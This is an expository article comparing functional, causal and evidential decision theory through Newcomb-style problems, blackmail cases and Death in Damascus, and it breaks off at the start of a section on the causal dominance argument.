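# Functional decision theory: whether doing better makes its choices rational

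## Three decision theories and the problems on which they disagree

Functional decision theory (FDT) is an account of which act an agent should rationally choose, given what she believes and wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed it as a rival to the two standard theories in philosophy, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). In FDT, an agent's choice is the output of a decision procedure that other people or machines may also be running or modelling, and she should take all of them into account when choosing that output. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who choose this way get more of what they want. Few academic decision theorists have adopted the theory. A common reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that a trait can be worth having even though the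 acts it produces are irrational.

The three theories agree whenever everything that varies with the agent's act is an effect of it. They disagree when something varies with the act without being caused by it, such as a prediction somebody has already made about what the agent will do. Philosophers have devised a few problems with this feature, and much of the argument relies on five of them.

### Expected utility and three ways to calculate it

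EDT, CDT and FDT are all versions of the rule that an agent should maximise expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of those outcomes.

The probabilities have to take the act into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as fixed when studying would raise it. Suppose passing adds 100 to his utility, studying subtracts 10, and his chance of passing is 90% if he studies and 40% if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, and not studying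 has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 = 40.

In general, where *a* is an act, *s* a state of the world, and u(*a*, *s*) the utility of doing *a* in state *s*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* if *a*) × u(*a*, *s*)

The sign Σ stands for the sum over all the possible states. Everything in dispute between the three theories is in the "if".

EDT reads it as ordinary conditional probability, the probability that the agent would give to *s* on learning that she had done *a*:

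EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × u(*a*, *s*)

An agent who follows this formula picks the act that would be the best news. Any correlation between act and state affects the sum, whatever its origin. Probabilities conditional on *a* are undefined when P(*a*) is zero, so an agent who is already certain she will not perform an act cannot compare it with the others. The verdicts below assume she has no such certainty.

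Causal decision theorists object that evidence and influence are different things. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. That is evidence that the next toss will come up heads too, but the first toss does nothing to the second. A decision, on their view, should go by what the act brings about. One way to write this uses an operator from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(*a*), which stands for an intervention that sets the act to *a*:

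EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(*a*)) × u(*a*, *s*)

Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, sets out the calculation. The agent draws a graph with a node for each relevant variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. She fixes the node for her act at *a* and recalculates the probabilities of every node downstream. All other nodes keep the probabilities they had before. Causal decision theory has other formulations, some of them older. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 to use the probability of the conditional "if I did *a*, *s* would obtain", and David Lewis and Brian Skyrms each included the causal facts in the states themselves. All these versions give the same answer in Newcomb's problem, the best known of the five.

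FDT keeps Pearl's operator and moves the point of intervention. Let *F* be the output of the function by which the agent reaches her decision, given her beliefs and her situation. Then:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(*F* = *a*)) × u(*a*, *s*)

The graph now has arrows from *F* to the agent's act and to anything else in the world that computes or models the same function. When the agent imagines a different output from *F*, all of these change together. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, summarizes this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

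In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill contrasts the three theories by which correlations between an act and the world they count. EDT counts all of them, while CDT counts only those the act causes. FDT counts the causal ones and adds only those that would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output.

### Subjunctive dependence

The extra arrows in FDT's graph represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each given 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, anybody who sees it can be fairly sure that the other does too. No signal passes between the calculators, and their designs may be completely different. The displays match because both calculators compute the same sum. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends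 on that function.

Two calculators would agree on a sum even without a common cause. Any two on Earth share some history, so Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of calculators on different sides of the universe, one made by humans and one by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves. They treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends on the sum both causally and subjunctively. Coincidence doesn't count as subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither color depends on the other, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink had the scribe bought a green one.

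A good predictor is related to the agent roughly as the two calculators are related to each other. To predict what the agent will do, the predictor builds some representation of her, such as a mental picture, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If the representation is accurate, it yields the same answer the agent reaches, for the same reason that both calculators reach 7336. If it contains errors, the two answers are still connected, but less strongly.

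If a function returns "take one box" on a certain input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. To evaluate the other option, an agent must therefore suppose something logically impossible, that the same function returned "take both" on that input. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula works only for an agent who already has a correct graph of what depends on what. They think it is clear enough what the graph should contain in the five problems, though critics dispute even that.

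### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. She has already made her prediction and gone. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Here and in the other problems, dollars are units of utility.

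| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Someone who follows EDT takes one box, because she treats her choice as evidence about what is in box B. Given that she one-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing has an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, it is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing has an expected utility of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

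A follower of CDT reasons that nothing she does now can alter what is in box B. She therefore uses the same probability *p* that the box is full when she evaluates each choice. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. The table shows the same difference in each column, so philosophers say that two-boxing dominates. She takes both boxes and usually finds box B empty, because a good predictor will have foreseen her reasoning.

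FDT gives the same expected payoffs as EDT here but calculates them differently. The functional agent intervenes on the output of her decision function, and both her act and the prediction depend on that output. Box B is full with probability 0.99 if the function returns "one box" and 0.01 if it returns "both boxes". Her expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so she takes one box.

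Once she has concluded that she will one-box, she is 99% sure that box B holds the million, and she could take another $1,000 by switching to both boxes. She doesn't switch, because to work out what would happen if she did, she has to imagine her decision function returning "both boxes", and in that scenario the predictor, who modelled the function, has probably left box B empty. She need not believe that causes run backwards in time. She accepts that no signal travels from her hand to the prediction, and denies only that it makes sense to imagine her decision coming out differently while an accurate model of it stays the same.

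Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If her accuracy is *q*, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 by the evidential calculation, and two-boxing is worth (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing comes out ahead when *q* exceeds 0.5005. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, found the same threshold in a more general form. If the predictor is better at recognising one-boxers than two-boxers, the average of the two accuracies must exceed the threshold. The threshold is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. With $100,000 in box A instead of $1,000, it would rise to 55%.

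For FDT, the threshold applies only to the extent that the predictor's accuracy comes from subjunctive dependence. Soares and Levinstein give the example of a predictor that bases its predictions only on eye colour, when 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed functional agent who knows this will take both boxes. The prediction about her would have been the same whatever her decision function returned, so she treats the contents of box B as fixed, as a causal agent would.

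### The psychological twin and the smoking lesion

The prisoner's dilemma with a psychological twin has no predictor. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason the same way from the same considerations, but neither can affect what the other does.

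These payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, and Lewis showed that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000 from a transparent box, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves her own thousand. One way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of her in the same predicament and watch, and the other prisoner is such a replica. The replica need not be a good one, because the prediction only has to be more than 50.05% accurate. Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand, however alike the prisoners were and however certain they were that they would decide alike.

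A follower of CDT therefore defects, because defecting gains her $1,000 whatever her twin does. A follower of EDT cooperates because her cooperation would be excellent evidence that her twin cooperates too. A follower of FDT also cooperates. She believes that she and her twin are going through the same reasoning, so her decision settles what both of them do. Either they both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, or they both defect and get $1,000 each.

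The smoking lesion problem, which goes back to Skyrms, is the first one here on which FDT and EDT disagree. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

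EDT's expected-value calculation for Newcomb's problem also applies to the smoking lesion problem, with refraining in place of one-boxing and smoking in place of two-boxing. If smokers have the lesion and abstainers do not, refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so a follower of EDT refrains. But refraining does not lower her risk of cancer, because she already either has the lesion or does not. A follower of CDT therefore smokes.

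The functional agent smokes too. A lesion, unlike a predictor, does not act on a model of how she decides, so her graph has no arrow from her decision function to the cancer. To make the calculation exact, Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent one of two sets of desires, depending on whether she has the lesion, and hide from her which one she has. Smoking then beats refraining by $1,000 times the probability that she has the lesion.

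The example is a weaker argument against EDT than its fame suggests. Ellery Eells pointed out that an agent normally knows what she wants. If she notices that she wants to smoke, she already has the bad news, and smoking gives her no further evidence. An evidential agent who reasons this way smokes, but the same reasoning can lead her to two-box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of the criticism. They add that nobody would smoke in a population that followed EDT, so the correlation that deters the agent would not exist. They call the problem badly confused, recommend that philosophers abandon it, and rest their case against EDT on other examples. The problem is still the standard illustration of how one theory can recommend both one-boxing and smoking.

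### Choosing after the prediction is in plain view

In Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, box B is transparent as well, so the agent can see whether it contains the million before she chooses. We therefore have to specify exactly what the predictor predicts. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind *upon seeing that both boxes are full*. What the agent would do on seeing box B empty doesn't affect whether the predictor fills it.

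The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, describes a less specific version in *On Functional Decision Theory*. His demon fills the box if it has predicted one-boxing and leaves it empty if it has predicted two-boxing, but Schwarz does not specify what the participant sees when making the predicted choice. This makes no difference for many agents, but it does for one described in Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, who takes both boxes when she sees box B full and only box B when she sees it empty. If the demon predicts that she will one-box, it fills the box and she two-boxes. If it predicts that she will two-box, it leaves the box empty and she one-boxes, so no prediction of what she will end up doing can come true. From here on, "the transparent problem" means Yudkowsky and Soares's version.

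Suppose the agent sees that both boxes are full. CDT and EDT agents both take this observation into account before calculating which choice is better. Since box B is certainly full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only box B yields $1,000,000. One-boxing no longer provides evidence about the contents of box B, so EDT agents now take both boxes, as CDT agents do. A reliable predictor will have foreseen this, so these agents will rarely see two full boxes.

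The functional agent uses her observation differently. She uses it to identify which output she is choosing, namely what her decision function returns on the input "both boxes full", and doesn't treat the million as fixed. If the function returns "one box" on that input, then with probability 0.99 the predictor fills box B and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs and leaves box B empty, and she takes the $1,000 from box A. Her expected payoff is $990,010. If the function returns "both boxes", she gets $1,000 with probability 0.99, because box B is empty, and $1,001,000 with probability 0.01, for an expected payoff of $11,000. So she takes only box B, even though she can see the $1,000 in box A. Followers of all three theories would take box A if they found box B empty, because in this version the predictor makes no prediction about that case.

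Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation in which the agent chooses a policy, which specifies an act for each thing she might observe, but this makes no difference to any of the five problems.

The last problem is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The question is whether the agent should pay once she is safely in the city.

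Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse to pay in the city. The follower of CDT has nothing further to gain by paying, and the follower of EDT already knows that she is safe, so paying would only be evidence of a loss. If they know this about themselves in the desert, neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver will most likely leave them there. The functional agent pays, because she treats the driver's judgement in the desert as depending on what her decision function returns in the city. She expects to lose $10,990 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000) if it returns "pay" and $990,000 if it returns "refuse".

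Yudkowsky and Soares describe paying the driver and one-boxing in the transparent problem as precisely equivalent, and the payoffs support this. Three results matter in the transparent problem: the agent gets $1,000,000 for leaving box A, $1,001,000 for taking both boxes when both are full, and $1,000 for taking box A when box B is empty. Subtracting $1,001,000 from each gives the hitchhiker's results: she loses $1,000 if she pays, nothing if she rides and refuses to pay, and $1,000,000 if the driver leaves her behind. The functional agent's advantage from the cooperative output is $979,010 in both problems.

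The verdicts for EDT in this table are those of its standard form, without Eells's refinement.

| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take only box B | Take both boxes | Take only box B |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a psychological twin | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Refrain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Transparent problem, on seeing both boxes full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take only box B |
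| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | Pay |

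## The case for functional decision theory

In the last two problems, a follower of FDT gives up $1,000 that followers of both standard theories would keep. FDT's defenders admit that such choices look strange, but they argue that an agent who reliably makes them gets more of what she wants, and that a theory of rational choice should be judged by this.

### From a blog post to the *Journal of Philosophy*

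In his January 2008 blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky gave the standard that made him want a decision theory, which he said he had worked out but not yet published: "Rational agents should WIN." He argued against what he reported as the dominant view among decision theorists, that Newcomb's predictor simply rewards people with irrational dispositions. The predictor fills the box for anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning. Yudkowsky could imagine other beings that reward people for carrying a certain gene, or for picking the last option in alphabetical order because it comes last, and a two-boxer could fairly complain about those.

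Yudkowsky also answers an imaginary exchange from James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Rachel takes the thousand dollars, while Irene refuses it and gets rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were the refusing type, but insists that she wants Irene's options and does not endorse her choice. Yudkowsky replies that Irene differed only in what she chose, and Rachel could have made the same choice. He thinks nobody should claim to be more rational than another person while envying that person only for their choice.

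The theory he had shelved became timeless decision theory (TDT), which people began to discuss in 2009. Yudkowsky set it out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). An agent who follows TDT chooses as if she were determining the output of the abstract computation she carries out. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *timeless decision theory*, Wei Dai devised updateless decision theory (UDT) in response to Yudkowsky's writing on TDT. An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility by her prior, the probabilities she assigned before observing anything, and follows it whatever she then observes.

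In a 2017 announcement titled *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes FDT as the successor to TDT and a generalisation of UDT, with fewer philosophical commitments than UDT. On MIRI's account, TDT's mistake was to condition on observations. This step leads causal and evidential agents to take both boxes in the transparent problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) already contained two of the ideas behind FDT: choosing policies, and reasoning about what would follow if a function had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a decision procedure that artificial systems could approximate.

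In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares claim to have found one simple rule that lets an agent do better than both standard theories without a special adjustment for each problem. They don't claim to have discovered that an agent can do better, which philosophers had known since Allan Gibbard and William Harper's work of 1978, and they credit David Gauthier, Wolfgang Spohn and others with ideas similar to their own. Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal whose editors rejected it after a round of revisions, but the *Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* in May 2020.

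### Three arguments for leaving the thousand dollars

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT's answer to the transparent problem, where the theory looks least attractive, with three arguments.

The argument from precommitment starts with an agent who knows in advance that she will face the problem and can bind herself before the predictor examines her. She would bind herself to one-box whether she followed CDT or EDT. Even CDT recommends this, because the binding causes the predictor to fill box B. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. The predictor treats an agent who does this the same as one who has bound herself, and the only difference is that binding oneself takes foresight and often resources.

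Yudkowsky anticipated the causal decision theorist's reply that an agent can consistently bind itself to one-box beforehand but refuse to leave box A behind afterwards, because binding itself causes box B to be full, while leaving box A behind only loses $1,000. He answers that two decisions should count as equivalent if the agents who make them get the same outcomes. Someone who resolved last week to one-box and someone who decides on the spot both leave with the million, as long as the predictor foresees both equally well. He admits that this "only thinly conceals the root of the disagreement", since a causal decision theorist cares about what a decision causes and not only about what the people who make it receive.

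EDT agents can also disagree with their earlier selves, as Yudkowsky shows with Newcomb's Soda. An experimenter gives each subject one of two sodas at random. Chocolate Soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drank it receives $1,000,000 after the study. Vanilla Soda creates an unconscious desire for vanilla ice cream, and drinking it earns nothing. Each subject then picks an ice cream, and those who eat vanilla get an extra $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who picked chocolate had drunk Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who picked vanilla had drunk Vanilla Soda.

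After drinking the soda, a follower of EDT values chocolate ice cream at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so she eats chocolate. If she could commit to a flavour before drinking, her chance of getting Chocolate Soda would be 50% either way, which would make vanilla worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. She would therefore commit to vanilla, but if she can't commit in advance, she eats chocolate and loses $1,000 as a result.

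The argument from the value of information is mainly an argument against EDT. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off, but an evidential agent does expect this in the transparent problem. If she can see into box B, she will take both boxes on finding them full, and her expected payoff is $11,000. If she wears a blindfold, and the predictor foresees this, she is back in the original Newcomb's problem, where she one-boxes and expects $990,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. A causal agent would pay nothing for it, because she takes both boxes either way. For a functional agent, the information is worth $10. She expects $990,000 with the blindfold and $990,010 without it, because seeing an empty box B lets her take the $1,000 from box A.

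This argument is only as strong as the principle behind it, which is safest when nobody reacts to what the agent would do with the information. In games between people, a player can gain by being known to be ignorant, and an evidential decision theorist could say that an agent facing a predictor can gain in the same way.

The argument from utility is the simplest. Followers of CDT and EDT will almost always find box B empty, and followers of FDT will almost always find it full, so followers of FDT get more. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine hearing that a beloved daughter follows FDT. Supporters of all three theories could agree that this is great news, because she will get more of what she wants out of life. They think it would be strange if parents had reason to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

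They say that this third argument gives the other two their "teeth". They have no objection in principle to an agent who precommits or avoids information, and would plausibly endorse either practice if it were important for getting more utility. But an agent who needs to do these things pays for something a follower of FDT gets free, and loses heavily when she has no chance to buy it. A reader who doesn't think that a theory should be judged by how its followers fare will not be much troubled by either disadvantage. Such a reader could also welcome the news about the daughter, as Rachel would, and still think that some of the daughter's choices are mistaken.

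### Paying a driver and refusing a blackmailer

Parfit's hitchhiker shows how large the difference in utility can be. If death in the desert counts as zero, an agent who would pay expects 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and one who would not expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. A causal agent in the desert would therefore pay up to $979,010 for a device that forced her to pay the driver later.

The driver does not need to be nearly that accurate. If his accuracy is *q* for both kinds of passenger, a payer does better on average whenever *q* × $999,000 exceeds (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000, that is, whenever *q* is above about 50.03%.

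In the hitchhiker problem, the functional agent pays although she could keep the money. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss Mechanical Blackmail, a problem they take from Soares and Fallenstein, in which a blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. The blackmailer has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay on receiving the blackmail letter. The functional agent receives the letter and refuses to pay, although paying the $1,000 would save her from losing $1,000,000.

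Followers of CDT and EDT both pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. A blackmailer who understands this can safely threaten them, so both would pay to bind themselves in advance to refuse. The functional agent compares two outputs of her decision function on the input "letter received". She refuses, because a blackmailer who predicts her perfectly would send the letter if the output were "pay", and she would lose $1,000, but would never start the program if it were "refuse".

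The calculation changes if the blackmailer makes mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A refuser then loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average. The authors assume that someone who pays always gets the letter, and so loses $1,000. Refusing is the better policy if *e* is below 0.1%.

| Blackmailer's error rate | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from paying | Better policy |
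|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the functional agent refuses to pay when the error rate is 0.09% but pays when it is 0.011%. The second figure must be a misprint for 0.11%, since a lower error rate strengthens the case for refusing.

The blackmailer has to be far more accurate than the driver before the functional agent behaves differently from the causal agent, because a refuser whom the blackmailer misjudges loses $1,000,000, while a payer whom the driver believes loses only her fare. At an error rate of 0.09%, about nine refusers in every 10,000 will receive a letter, know that the blackmailer has made a mistake, and let the program run when $1,000 would stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and say that the agent should refuse because being the kind of agent who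 refuses is advantageous, even if she gets low utility in the situation she is actually in. They expect readers to resist the idea that anyone should do this in real life.

### Problems less disputed than Newcomb's

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares write that Newcomb's problem "cannot be counted as dispositive" because intuitions about it are so divided. They therefore look for cases where one answer seems clearly right.

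Defenders of functional decision theory use a case called XOR Blackmail against evidential decision theory (EDT). An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: the house is sound and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she won't pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

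An evidential agent pays, because given the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is *t*, refusers expect to lose *t* × $1,000,000, and payers expect to lose that plus (1 − *t*) × $1,000, since they also pay whenever the house is sound. CDT and FDT agents both refuse. This is a better example against EDT than the smoking lesion. Eells's defence doesn't help here, because the evidential agent pays even when she knows her own mind perfectly.

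Levinstein and Soares argue against CDT using variants of an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death tells the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and she dies if they are in the same city. Death has already decided where he will be, based on a perfect prediction of her choice. In a version they take from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, she values her life at $1,000, travel is free, and for $1 she can buy a truly random coin to decide for her. Death can predict whether she buys the coin but not how it lands.

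Without the coin she is certain to die, but with it she has an even chance of surviving, worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. A causal agent treats Death's location as fixed. If she thinks he is in Damascus with probability *d*, then staying is worth (1 − *d*) × $1,000 and leaving is worth *d* × $1,000. One of these is always at least $500, which is more than $499, so she doesn't buy the coin. A functional agent supposes that if her deliberation ended in "Aleppo", Death would be in Aleppo, so she buys the coin.

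Levinstein and Soares allow that some version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a case aimed at every standard version. The agent can now also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If Death finds her there, she gets to talk with the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501 to her. Her payoffs, with the cost of the climb deducted, are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
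|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing pays less than either alternative wherever Death is, so no agent who follows causal decision theory climbs. But Death will be wherever the agent goes, so she gets $500 if she climbs and nothing if she doesn't. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) both climb.

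A causal decision theorist can reply that it is never rational to choose a dominated option. Yudkowsky and Soares think this assumes what is in dispute. To say that one option dominates another, we have to decide what to hold fixed while we imagine the agent switching between them. The causal decision theorist holds Death's location fixed, while a functional decision theorist holds fixed the accuracy of Death's prediction, which makes climbing the best option. Yudkowsky and Soares think the causal decision theorist is like someone who imagines a working calculator giving a wrong answer to 6288 + 1048 while the true sum stays the same. Every expected-utility theory has its own notion of dominance, so Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare theories by how much utility their followers get.

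They also describe cases without a predictor. Ten people each decide whether to spend $1,000 to vote, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if all ten vote. If they all know that they all follow CDT, none of them votes unless they are already convinced that the others will. Ten followers of FDT recognise that they are reasoning alike, and vote. In another case, a woman would gain a great deal by getting fit but dislikes each visit to the gym. If next week's decision is the same as this week's in every relevant respect, a follower of FDT concludes that going this week settles whether she will keep going. These cases make the theory look less like a response to science fiction, but they depend on a very close match between decisions, which is easier to stipulate than to find in an electorate or in one person's moods from week to week.

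### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky and Soares don't number the steps of their case, but it can be put like this:

1. In fair problems, where payoffs depend only on how the agent behaves in the problem, followers of FDT do at least as well as followers of CDT and EDT, and sometimes better.
2. Followers of CDT and EDT, if they could choose in advance how to make their later decisions, would choose to become agents who do better in this way.
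3. A follower of FDT who had the same choice would keep FDT.
4. A theory of rational choice should not advise its followers to replace it.
5. Therefore, the choices that FDT recommends are rational.

The support for premise 1 comes from examples. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have failed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they have no formal definition of fairness and no proof. Murder Lesion, a case Levinstein and Soares take from Joyce, shows that "do better" must be interpreted carefully. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A hit is worth 10 and a miss −30. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people bold and spoils their aim. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot and always hit. Two-thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion, and shooters average about −17, while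 people who don't shoot get 0.

Levinstein and Soares read the case as one in which FDT recommends shooting. They argue that when the agent's decision procedure controls her act, she should use the original 20% chance of a lesion, which gives shooting an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Shooters do badly on average only because of something that no decision theory could change. This defence is reasonable, but it means that comparing the average payoffs of people who act differently is not enough to establish premise 1.

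Premise 2 goes back to Yudkowsky's work on TDT, where he argues that causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent "on a large class of problems". His argument leaves open exactly which theory they would install.

For premise 3, Yudkowsky and Soares return to the blackmail letter. A functional agent who has received the letter doesn't want to switch temporarily to CDT and pay, even though she might seem to have every reason to. When she evaluates the switch, she imagines that her decision procedure is one that finds a way to pay on receiving such letters. Blackmailers would then target her more often, and she would lose more overall. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT is stable in this sense in fair problems "so far as we know". The claim has to be modest, since Yudkowsky had remarked in 2010 that he had never seen a formal framework for computing the relative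 expected utility of different decision algorithms.

Yudkowsky points out that premise 4 is false if applied to every possible problem. Suppose that a superintelligence will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without thinking about the consequences. Any sensible agent who could change how she decides would do so, and this is no criticism of her earlier method. He therefore counts the wish to change as a sign of irrationality only in problems where everyone who makes the same decision gets the same payoff. Some causal decision theorists reject the premise even with that restriction. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and Joyce as accepting that a rational agent's plans and later choices can conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory of choice endorses.

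Premises 2 and 4 together count against CDT and EDT. By premise 3, FDT avoids the same objection, but that gives us little reason to accept it. Yudkowsky describes a causal agent so proud of her clear thinking that no sum of money would persuade her to think differently. She would never replace her theory either, and he calls her consistent "only trivially". So premise 1 must be the reason to prefer FDT to other theories that endorse themselves. Premises 2 to 4 are also about which theory an agent would choose to have, while the conclusion is about something different. Levinstein and Soares stress in a note that FDT tells an agent which acts to perform, not which algorithm to have. To reach the conclusion, we need a reason to think that if it is rational to have the theory, the acts it recommends are rational too.

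### Whether the functional agent is deluded about the past

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves raise a reason to distrust the theory even if functional agents do well in all these problems. The functional agent behaves as though she could control a mathematical function, and through it a prediction that somebody made last week. If that is a delusion, these problems happen to reward it, and we should not expect it to serve her well elsewhere.

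Defenders of functional decision theory answer doubts about whether a functional agent controls her decision function's output by comparing her to a causal agent in a deterministic world. Given the past and the laws of nature, only one of the causal agent's options can occur. She still imagines taking each of them, works out what would follow and picks the best, and causal decision theorists don't call this a delusion. The functional agent does the same with the outputs of her decision function, only one of which is possible. The defenders argue that any principled reason to deny that she controls the output is equally a reason to deny that the deterministic causal agent controls her act.

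Yudkowsky and Soares add that causal agents imagine impossible things too. Suppose a causal agent leaves a perfect predictor's game with $1,000. If we ask what would have happened had she taken only box B, she will say that she would have left with nothing, which means imagining that a perfect predictor made a mistake. A functional agent holding a blackmail letter says that if she were to refuse, the letter would not have come. Neither agent has a false belief about the actual world. The functional agent knows that she is holding the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the imagined scenarios as tools for ranking options, which an agent can use without believing that the scenarios are real.

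This is a good answer to the charge of false belief, but it doesn't make the two theories equal. When a deterministic causal agent imagines acting otherwise, her supposition conflicts with the past or the laws of nature, but it still describes a coherent world. A functional agent's supposition conflicts with mathematics, and nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow from it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison works best while the agent is deliberating and doesn't yet know which output is impossible. It helps less once she has decided and wants to know what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

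## Why causal and evidential decision theorists reject its choices

Opponents of FDT can accept nearly all of the arithmetic in its favour. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, functional agents usually leave with a million dollars, and causal and evidential agents usually leave with a thousand. The opponents deny that these averages show what an agent should do once the boxes are in front of her. Causal decision theorists deny this in every version of the problem. Evidential decision theorists deny it only when the agent has seen what is in box B, so they use the argument from riches against CDT but have to resist it when defenders of FDT use it against them.

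### The dominance argument

The causal decision theorist's main argument for taking both boxes is short:

1. The predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that.
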